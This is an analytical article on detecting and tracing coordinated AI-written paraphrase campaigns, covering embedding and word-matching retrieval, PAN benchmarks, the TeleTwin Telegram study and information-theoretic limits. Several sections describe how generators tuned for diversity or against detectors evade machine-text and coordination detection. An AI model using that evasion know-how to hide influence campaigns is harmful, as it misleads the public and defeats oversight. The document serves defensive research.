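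Paraphrases should be easier to find than papers on the same question, because they also share their particular claims. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023), an embedding model trained on paraphrases gave different translations of the same paragraph from a novel an average similarity score of 0.76, compared with 0.09 for random paragraphs from the same book. But paragraphs of a novel describe different scenes, while two strangers complaining about a pool closing may make the same points. Conversely, according to *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025), reports of one election from different points of view may have little in common.

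*Amplification to Synthesis* used a minimum group size to separate coordinated posts from posts by people who happened to write about the same thing. This removes small groups that form by chance, but a big news event can produce thousands of similar posts without any coordination.

Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in whether funding "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one sentence was changed to its opposite. A model like this would probably barely distinguish a post that dates England's World Cup win to 1962 from one with the correct year, although that mistake is some of the best evidence of a shared source.

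One solution is to combine embeddings with specific details. *TIBlender* (2026), a system that groups social media posts about cyberattacks, first links posts that contain the same technical traces of an attack. It uses embeddings only to place posts without such traces, because grouping posts by similar wording alone could merge different campaigns.

### Looking up a known source

Matching is easier when the investigator has a collection that may contain the source. Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI companies store everything their models write, so that anyone could check a suspicious text against the stored ones. The text's score is its highest similarity to any stored text, and they set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would count as matches.

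In a test on databases of 15 million texts from a Google model, the search detected 97% of paraphrases when the stored texts were in the style of books and 80% when they were in the style of Wikipedia. With only a million stored texts, the Wikipedia figure was 90%. A paraphrase counted as detected if any stored text was similar enough, so these rates don't show how often the closest match was the actual source.

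BM25, a standard search-engine formula that doesn't use embeddings, was the best search method in these tests. It scores the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight, much like tf-idf. In a smaller test, where three models had answered the same questions, BM25 detected 95% of one model's heavily reworded answers, compared with 75% for embeddings. With only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), it detected fewer than a quarter of paraphrases, and its accuracy stopped improving at around 50 tokens.

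Only the company that runs a model can build such a database, and nobody can build one for models that people run on their own computers. Repeated rewriting also weakens the method. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a 75% drop in accuracy after five rounds of paraphrasing, but adds that the texts' meaning may have changed by then.

PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis, has since tested many other systems. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that used pairs of scientific papers on similar subjects. The organisers replaced some paragraphs of one paper with AI paraphrases of paragraphs from the other, and the systems had to find the paraphrases and match them to the originals. The organisers also ran the systems on an older PAN test set, made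 before chatbots were widely used. Recall is the share of copied passages that a system finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

| System | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, older set | Precision, older set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings, by paragraph | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| E5 embeddings, by sentence | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Word overlap, then a trained classifier | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
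| Word matching from 2012 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

Linq, which the organisers added after the competition, found most of the AI paraphrases, but more than half of what it reported was wrong. Its recall halved on the older set. Splitting that set into paragraphs was a poor choice and explains part of the drop, but the E5 system compared sentences and did even worse. Every team had tuned its system on the 2025 data, and the results suggest this tuning doesn't carry over well to other collections.

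Some of the false alarms came from confusing topic with source. The organisers had included paragraphs that a model reworded without using the other paper. A system using Llama embeddings flagged these about twice as often as it flagged copied ones. The organisers say this happened because they had deliberately paired papers on similar subjects, so most of the paragraphs were alike anyway.

The 2026 task was closer to a real search. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write fake papers from two to four genuine ones. The systems then had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The models merged the sources step by step for the main test, while for a second test one model read three sources in a single prompt. The table shows the share of true sources among a system's first ten results.

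| System | Merged step by step | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence, BM25 and embeddings | 85.4% | not tested |
| BM25, paragraph by paragraph | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| BM25 and E5 embeddings | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| BM25 on whole papers | 57.7% | 55.0% |
| Linq embeddings | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| E5 embeddings alone | 43.3% | 53.4% |
| Matching numbers only | 17.0% | 8.7% |

Embeddings alone did worse than word matching, and did best when combined with it. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the success of BM25, a word-matching method, to technical terms, which often survive heavy paraphrasing. A short post about a swimming pool has far fewer of these terms. The winning system also searched with one sentence at a time, which makes sense for a text with several sources, since each sentence may still come from only one.

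In the step-by-step test, most systems found the last source in the chain more easily than the first two, which had been through more rewriting. No system found either source of one paper, which was about digital tools for mental well-being. The sources were about turning stories into videos and about image-recognition models, so the writing model had apparently invented the paper's subject.

The main test was easier than a real investigation in two ways. The organisers used other models to help select 200 papers that still contained traces of their sources. Every paper also had sources in the collection, so systems never had to decide whether a paper had any. The original plan in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) included that decision.

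### Campaigns hidden in real Telegram data

Coordination detectors compare accounts instead of single texts. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, used one to study 1.35 million videos about the 2024 US election. The detector connected accounts that behaved alike, for example by posting at similar times or linking to the same websites. It also compared what was said in the videos, using embeddings of their transcripts. It gave less weight to common behaviour, such as linking to a major news site, and removed weak connections to leave dense groups. The researchers found groups that looked coordinated, but they had no list of the accounts that really were coordinated, so they couldn't tell how many they had missed.

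*TeleTwin* solved this problem by adding invented campaigns to real data. The real data were 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. A language model then wrote the posts of 5, 10 or 20 extra channels, which existed only in the researchers' files. Each extra channel imitated a real channel's voice and had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's message. The campaign messages were all fictional. Some named an invented organisation, while others were vague, such as a rumour that a humanitarian corridor would open.

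The semantic detector counted pairs of posts from two channels that appeared within six hours of each other and had a similarity of at least 0.85. It then computed

w = c / √(n₁ n₂),

where c is the number of matching pairs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts from each channel. If channels with 100 and 400 posts have 40 matching pairs, w is 40/200, or 0.2. Without this correction, large news channels came out as the most suspicious, because they publish so many posts about the same events. A channel's final score was the sum of its five highest values of w.

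*TeleTwin* reports the AUC and the average precision. The AUC here is the probability that a campaign channel ranks above a real one, so 0.5 is chance. Average precision is more sensitive to the top of the list. For each campaign channel, it takes the share of channels at or above that rank that belong to the campaign, then averages these shares. If 100 channels include two from a campaign, ranked second and fifth, the AUC is 0.98, but the average precision is only (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45.

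Each campaign in this table had ten channels. All but the last two campaigns had four campaign posts per channel per day. The first four columns of numbers give the AUC for each detector, averaged over three versions of the campaign.

| Campaign | Identical text | Posting time | Word overlap | Embeddings | Campaign channels in embeddings' top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
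| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Same, half the channels in Russian | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, vague claims | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Same, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Borrowed voices, spread out, vague claims, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

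The identical-text detector failed on paraphrased posts, and the posting-time detector failed on posts spread over six hours. A fifth detector, based on shared links, worked only when the campaign used them. Embeddings found every campaign with four posts a day, even when half of its channels wrote in Russian.

At one post a day, embeddings were of little practical use. With up to 195 real channels in the ranking, an average of about 12 ranked above a campaign channel at an AUC of 0.94, and about 25 at 0.87. Average precision fell to 0.32 for the paraphrases and 0.18 for the borrowed voices. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. Vague claims alone didn't cause this, because embeddings still found vague campaigns with four posts a day.

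The perfect scores also depended on having many posts per channel. A channel with four campaign posts a day published 56 of them over two weeks. The test doesn't show how well embeddings would match single posts from hundreds of throwaway accounts. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested whether passages planted to mislead AI search tools could be found by their similarity to one another. Seven embedding models gave AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.74.

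### Who gets flagged by mistake

To catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign with borrowed voices, the *TeleTwin* researchers had to accept a threshold that also flagged about 17% of the real channels. The mistakes were very uneven:

| Group of real channels | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
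| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Some groups are small (only eight channels were Israeli), so the exact rates are uncertain. The bias can also change with the detector. During the war between Israel and Iran, the word-overlap detector flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

Many of the flagged channels relay reports from the same news agencies or echo one another. They are false alarms for someone looking for a hidden campaign, but some of their posts probably share a source text. A coordination detector flags accounts that behave unusually alike, and a common source is only one possible reason for the similarity.

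The researchers also hid campaigns in a simulation of Telegram, where one model wrote the posts of 100 channels in the style of real ones. There, the semantic detector's AUC for paraphrased campaigns fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the others. This was partly because campaign channels published more cover posts in the simulation, about 45 a day instead of 10. The main reason was probably that the simulated channels looked coordinated even without a campaign. The typical one had a coordination score of 6.1, compared with 0.14 for its real counterpart.

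This is an extreme case, because a single model wrote nearly everything in response to the same news. On real platforms, people and many models write the posts. But different models also tend to write similar things, so detection should get harder as AI writes more of the ordinary posts.

In some runs, the simulated channels could read the campaign's posts, and 10 to 15 of them restated its claims in their own words. The detector also flagged many of these channels. Their posts came from the campaign's message, but the channels weren't part of the campaign, so even a correct match in meaning can't identify the operator.

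Combining several signals may help, but they need to be combined carefully. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, scored Telegram channels on similarity of meaning, variety of vocabulary, bursts of posting and shared phrases. Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, scored high on similarity of meaning but came last overall. They conclude that no single signal is enough. However, Rybar ranked low partly because it writes in Russian and so shares few phrases with English-language channels. This language difference is not evidence that it acts independently.

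### Trees, style and meaning compared

Cosine similarity, like other measures of distance, can't show which of two texts came first. Neither can the spanning tree inside HDBSCAN, which can resemble a stemma but has no root. Posting times can help, although an operator can publish a later rewrite before an earlier one.

| | Tree-building | Stylometry | Clustering by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | If these texts share a source, which are most closely related? | Which known writer or model does this text most resemble? | Which texts have similar content? |
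| Data needed | Texts with enough comparable words or details, and outside evidence for the root | Writing samples from every candidate, and long texts or many posts | Any texts, plus background texts to set the threshold |
| Scale | Usually tens of texts | Many texts, but few candidates | Millions of texts |
| Main source of error | Mixed sources and convergence | Rewording that replaces the writer's style, or a missing candidate | Independent texts on the same topic |

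Clustering is the fastest of the three methods, so investigators will usually run it first, and its errors then affect the results of the other two. If it misses a quiet campaign, investigators never apply the other methods to those posts. As with a keyword search, the background texts for any later comparison should go through the same selection, which here means the same clustering with the same threshold.

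## What happens when the generator is tuned to make its outputs differ?

In most tests so far, researchers used an ordinary model to reword a text, without any training to make its rewordings differ from one another. Diversity tuning means training or steering a generator so that its outputs vary more. It has many innocent uses, such as getting ten different ideas for a story, so varied output isn't a sign of deception. But it can also remove the similarities that tracing depends on.

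A campaign can't vary everything. Its posts should differ as much as possible, but each one still has to deliver the message.

### Needed and optional traits

Suppose the message behind the posts about Marsh Lane pool is that the council is wrong to close it, because the council could afford a new boiler. Every post then has to mention the pool, the closure and the claim that the council has the money, but the other details are optional.

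| Trait | Does the message need it? | Do independent posts have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pool is closing | yes | nearly always |
| The council could afford a boiler | yes | often, if the writer opposes the closure |
| Comparison with the Christmas lights | no, another example would do | sometimes |
| £84,000 | no | sometimes |
| Joan Pike's "slow puncture" | no | rarely |
| World Cup win dated to 1962 | no | almost never |

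The generator can drop the traits that could identify the source, and those it has to keep are mostly ones that independent writers also use. The background texts also have to come from people who share the opinion in the texts being tested. If many are by supporters of the closure, the claim that the council has money will look like evidence of a shared source when it only reflects a shared view.

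The exception is an unusual message. If the campaign wants to spread a false story that the council has secretly sold the pool to a casino company, every post has to contain a claim that independent writers are very unlikely to invent. That shared claim is the best evidence of a common source in early posts, because people who believe the story will soon repeat it in their own words.

### Which evidence should go first

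Trees built by comparing words should fail first, since one thorough paraphrase already leaves few words to match. Ordinary training pushes models in this direction by making their answers more alike in meaning but no more alike in wording. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model, at different stages of the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the raw model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished assistants, while variety of wording stayed level or rose.

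In story writing, one assistant's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The rise in wording variety may be overstated, because Karouzos and colleagues ran the raw model with less randomness than its developers recommend, which can make a model repeat itself. Still, an untuned assistant seems to destroy the evidence needed for word-based trees but keep much of the evidence needed for content traits.

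Tuning the generator to vary its meaning should remove optional details next. It doesn't have to affect style, because a model can make ten different arguments with the same habits of phrasing. Stylometry should therefore keep working until someone tunes the generator to vary its style as well.

Similarity of meaning should be the last signal to disappear, because the posts still have to make the same point. But it is also the hardest to distinguish from a shared topic, and embeddings already missed the quiet campaigns in *TeleTwin*.

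### How much evidence each detail carries

The likelihood ratio from the earlier pool example weighs one particular text. To compare generators, we need the average weight over many texts. Statisticians measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)],

where P(x) is the probability of the outcome x if the text comes from the source, and Q(x) is its probability if the text doesn't. The divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for texts that do come from the source. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

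A detail is either present or absent. If rewrites keep it with probability p and background texts contain it with probability b, the formula becomes

D = p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − b)].

The background rate, b, is 0.1 throughout the table. With p = 0.6, each detail gives 0.75 nats of evidence on average, so ten independent details give 7.5 nats, which is the 1,820 to 1 in the earlier example. If tuning lowers p to 0.2, each detail gives only about 0.044 nats, and an investigator needs about 17 times as many details to reach the same total.

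| Share of rewrites that keep the detail | Average evidence per detail, in nats | Details needed to average 7.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.751 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.311 | 24 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 169 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 614 |
| 10% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0% | 0.105 | 71 |

No short message about a pool has 169 optional details. Seventeen posts with ten possible details each would together provide enough, provided that either all the posts come from the source or none do, and that the generator chooses details separately for each post.

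The last row shows that a missing detail can also be evidence of a common source. If one in ten independent writers mentions a detail, its absence from many posts in a campaign is evidence too. The detail provides no evidence only when the campaign mentions it exactly as often as independent writers do.

Rare details remain much more useful. If one background text in 10,000 has the World Cup mistake and 20% of rewrites keep it, the mistake gives 1.34 nats of evidence on average, nearly twice as much as an ordinary detail that 60% of rewrites keep.

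When retention matches the background rate for every detail, and for every combination of details, the details carry no evidence for any method to find. How much the campaign loses depends on its message. If the message is the common opinion that the pool should stay open, it loses fairly little. Every post can still oppose the closure, but the operator can't make sure that readers see the best arguments, because a thousand posts would quote Joan Pike no more often than a thousand independent posts do. Arguably, those posts no longer have a common source text, only a common opinion and perhaps a prompt. If the message is the casino story, the campaign loses all of it, because hardly any independent post contains the story and a campaign that matched the background would hardly ever tell it.

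### What training for diversity achieves

Researchers can already undo much of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues found. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models to give answers that were both good and different in meaning. They counted the distinct answers each model gave to repeated prompts. For the smaller model, the average was 5.28 before training, 2.08 after training for quality alone, and 5.49 after training for quality and diversity. For the larger model, the averages were 2.95, 2.31 and 4.26.

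The smaller model regained most of the variety that training for quality had removed, while the larger one became 44% more varied than it was at the start. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller model for different wording instead of different meaning, it reached only 3.59. A check on wording would have shown almost none of this, because between about 92% and 96% of four-word sequences were different in every version of the two models in the main comparison.

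One of their examples shows why these gains may not carry over to a campaign. When asked four times for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, the larger model answered "Amazon" every time. After diversity training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. An operator advertising one of these shops would have got at most two useful posts out of four. The two Bellroy answers gave mostly different reasons, but both mentioned the warranty and buying direct from the company, optional details that matched even though there was no source text.

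In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B invented characters and named more than 10% of them Astrid. The paper's training method made the characters' names, birthplaces and jobs up to 30% more varied than the original model's, and up to 45.6% more varied than after standard training. Diversity rose by 74.6% in a story task, but the model only had to supply five keywords for a title. Neither task required all the outputs to deliver one message, so the paper didn't measure the trade-off a campaign faces between varying its texts and preserving their message.

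Diversity tuning can also help an investigator, even if rewrites keep fewer details, because it makes accidental matches rarer. Suppose untuned models keep a detail in 60% of rewrites and include it in 40% of texts written without the source. The detail then gives an average of 0.081 nats of evidence per rewrite. If tuning lowers these rates to 30% and 10%, the average rises to 0.154 nats, almost twice as much. These rates are invented, and the benefit depends on most background texts coming from similarly tuned models.

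A generator could also learn the right amount of variety from examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on a few thousand human answers, all four were within 10% of the human rate. But very small training sets could widen the gap, and on one survey they pushed the best-calibrated model to more than twice the human rate.

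Skobelev and colleagues also proved that if C is the probability of a match, or more generally the average similarity of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then

|C(human) − C(model)| ≤ √D(human‖model).

A model whose output distribution is close enough to that of human writing must produce nearly as much variety as human writers do. If a campaign's posts are no more alike than independently written ones, a clustering program has no unusual similarity to detect.

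The reverse doesn't hold, because two sets of posts can be equally varied and still differ in content. Suppose 70% of independent posts blame the pool's closure on the boiler and 30% on staff shortages, while the campaign reverses these shares. Two posts picked at random from the same set match 58% of the time in either case. But each campaign post still gives 0.34 nats of evidence for the campaign on average, so twenty posts would give almost 7. Comparing content with the background can therefore detect a campaign that a measure of similarity would miss.

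Survey answers are also much simpler than posts, since the models picked from a fixed list of options. The surveys supplied plenty of human answers to learn from, but a local dispute about a swimming pool might not provide many human examples.

### Generators tuned against detectors

The best tests of detection against a tuned generator measure whether a detector can tell that a machine wrote a text, not whether it can trace texts to a common source. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tried several detectors on Reddit comments from models they had tuned to evade one of the detectors. One detector, FastDetectGPT, relies on how predictable each word is. Two others compare a comment with 100 examples of the untuned model's writing, one by meaning and one by style. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling machine comments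 from human ones.

| Generator | Predictability | Meaning | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Tuned to evade the predictability detector | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Tuned to evade the style detector | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Tuning pushed the predictability detector's score below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, so it tended to rank the machine's comments as more human than people's. The style detector's score barely changed, even when the generator was tuned against it. Its 100 examples gave it an advantage, although Rivera Soto and colleagues report that it also worked with examples from other models.

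We can learn little about clustering from the weak scores for meaning. That detector compared each comment with the average of 100 comments that didn't share its source, so there was no common message to find. A fair test of clustering would use many comments based on the same message.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that imitates individual human authors, and tuned it to evade detection. On single texts it defeated every detector they tried, including those based on style. Averaging a detector's scores over several texts restored detection. Five texts were enough for blog posts, but Reddit comments stayed hard to detect in batches of up to 50. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever detector did best at each batch size. An investigator would have to choose a detector without knowing which texts were AI-written.

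The rewriter changed the meaning more than plain paraphrasing did, with an average similarity to the original of 0.85 compared with 0.93. Much of the content can still survive. One comment about *Game of Thrones* said that the suspense was killing the writer, that the dogs were a nice consolation, and that a "Ramsay Snow reveal" might still come. The rewrite was slangy and had no full stops, but it kept all three points in the same order. This is only one example, and Rivera Soto and colleagues didn't count surviving details, but it suggests that a generator can lose its style and still keep the traits that would link its posts to a source.

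Other studies agree that tuning can badly damage a detector, but how badly depends on the detector. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), one detector caught 99% of machine texts at a 5% false-alarm rate, but fewer than 20% after researchers tuned the generators to shift their style. A detector that used many linguistic features lost only about 1% of its accuracy when the researchers removed its ten most useful features. Using many weak clues makes a method harder to defeat, which is a reason to compare many details of a post.

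*Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) reports attacks that reduced accuracy at spotting automated accounts by up to 48%. A defence that combined several language models was still 86% accurate against attacks adapted to it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a broader stress test in which no detector withstood all four kinds of attack.

Prompting alone seems to be much less effective against methods based on style. When Rivera Soto and colleagues asked a model to write like a particular author, the style detector's AUC stayed at 0.98. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports a similar result.

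### Pooling many texts

The recovery in large batches fits a general result. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that a detector's errors have a lower limit set by the total variation distance between the two kinds of text,

δ = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

If rewrites and background texts are equally common, even the best possible detector is wrong at least ½(1 − δ) of the time. For a single detail, δ is the difference between how often it appears in rewrites and how often it appears in background texts. If the detail appears in 60% of rewrites and 10% of background texts, the best guess based on it is wrong 25% of the time. The error rate rises to 45% if the detail appears in only 20% of rewrites.

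More texts help as long as δ isn't zero. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of texts needed grows as 1/δ², so halving the gap requires about four times as many. The table of details shows nearly the same relationship. When retention falls from 20% to 15%, the gap to the background halves and the number of details needed rises from 169 to 614.

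This rule underestimates the evidence from rare details. If a certain mistake appears in 10% of rewrites and in one background text in 10,000, the gap is about 0.1, the same as for the detail with rates of 20% and 10%. But the mistake gives 0.60 nats of evidence, 13 times as much.

In other ways the theory is too optimistic. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that it assumes both distributions are known and the texts are independent. An investigator has only estimates of the rates, and collecting more suspicious posts doesn't correct errors in those estimates.

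The investigator also has to pool the right posts. Rivera Soto and colleagues knew which texts came from the same system, and a platform knows which posts belong to one account. If a campaign uses each account for only one post, account records don't show which posts belong together. Suppose half the posts in a pool are unrelated to the source, and each detail appears in 20% of campaign posts and 10% of the others. Each detail then appears in 15% of the pool, and the investigator needs nearly four times as many details as with a pool of only campaign posts.

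Generators may also be designed to account for pooling. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) presents a system for protecting writers' privacy when someone may combine many of a writer's texts.

### Mixing several sources

Contamination, where a copy has more than one source, also weakens the evidence. Suppose that posts contain six optional details on average, and that the generator picks them independently from one or more messages with ten details each. With one message, retention is 60% and a post gives 7.5 nats of evidence. With two, retention falls to 30% and a post gives 3.1 nats across the twenty possible details. With four, retention falls to 15% and a post gives only 0.5 nats across forty details.

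These figures apply to an investigator who knows all four messages. An investigator who knows only one would get about 0.12 nats per post.

Mixing sources can also leave a distinctive combination of details. If one independent post in 100 draws on the council's press release, and one in 100 on a councillor's blog, only about one in 10,000 should draw on both, assuming people come across them separately. A group of posts that all combine the two would be suspicious even if each borrowed detail were fairly common. The investigator would have to check whether people could have found both sources together, since a newspaper article may have quoted both.

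Trees handle such mixtures badly, and it may be hard even to recognise that mixing is the problem. Ritch measured how well distances between AI models fit a tree with a score called δ, which is unrelated to the δ above. For any four items, add up the two distances in each of the three possible pairings. In a perfect tree, the two largest sums are equal. The score is

δ = (largest − middle) / (largest − smallest),

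so 0 means a perfect fit. The ferry sentences have sums of 3, 7 and 9, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. Using distances between the models' weights, Ritch found an average of 0.03 within a family of related models and 0.27 across families.

For rewrites in a star, the three sums differ only by chance, so δ could be anything from 0 to 1. A high δ could therefore mean mixed sources, a star, or texts with no common source.

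### Fixed and adaptive tests

Test results from a fixed generator show how well a method works only until the operator changes something. After that, old measurements can be worse than none. Suppose an investigator measured a retention rate of 60%, but the operator has since tuned the generator and lowered the rate to 20%. A typical rewrite now contains two of the ten details. With the outdated rate, the likelihood ratio is 6² × (0.4/0.9)⁸, or about 18 to 1 against the true source. With the correct rate, it is about 1.6 to 1 in favour.

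The background texts also change. Schnell describes human and AI writing as two families of distributions that shift over time, because developers replace models and people change how they write as they get used to AI. An investigator should therefore collect background texts from the same weeks as the suspicious posts and try a range of plausible retention rates instead of one.

In an adaptive test, someone who knows the method retunes the generator to evade it, and the researchers measure again, sometimes with very different results. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' first experiment, the style detector looked almost impossible to evade, but their own rewriter then defeated it on single texts. Even a good result in an adaptive test covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

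Investigators have one lasting advantage because an operator can't retune posts that others have already saved. Investigators can test those posts with methods developed later, which the operator couldn't have prepared for.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of tree-building methods on texts from a diversity-tuned generator. Yax and colleagues and Ritch built trees of models, and Zammit's paraphrases were mild ones from an ordinary model. A useful experiment could go like this:

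1. Write about 50 messages on a few subjects. Each has two or three needed points and twenty optional details drawn at random from a longer list, including some invented mistakes. The random draw shows how often two messages share details by accident.
2. Have an untuned model and several increasingly tuned versions reword the messages in stars, chains and mixtures, and record every step. Human readers check whether each post still delivers its message.
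3. Collect real posts on the same subjects as background, and have the same models write others without a source. Simulated posts aren't enough by themselves, because they can be far too alike, as in *TeleTwin*.
4. Give the posts, without labels, to people who use word-based trees, trees of details, stylometry, embeddings or likelihood ratios.
5. Score detection, grouping and reconstruction separately, and include collections with no common source to count the false alarms.
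6. Retune the generators against the most successful methods and repeat the test with new messages. Keep back at least one method that played no part in the tuning.

The main result would be a curve showing how much evidence of a common source remains at each level of tuning, alongside the share of posts that still convey the intended message. If the evidence disappears while nearly every post still conveys the message, tracing by content is unlikely to work against such generators. If the posts lose the message first, operators will have to accept some risk of being traced.

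The chains would test trees better than a star does. A star has no smaller groups for a tree to show, so counting shared details should work about as well. If trees of details can't beat that count on chains either, there would be little reason to build them.
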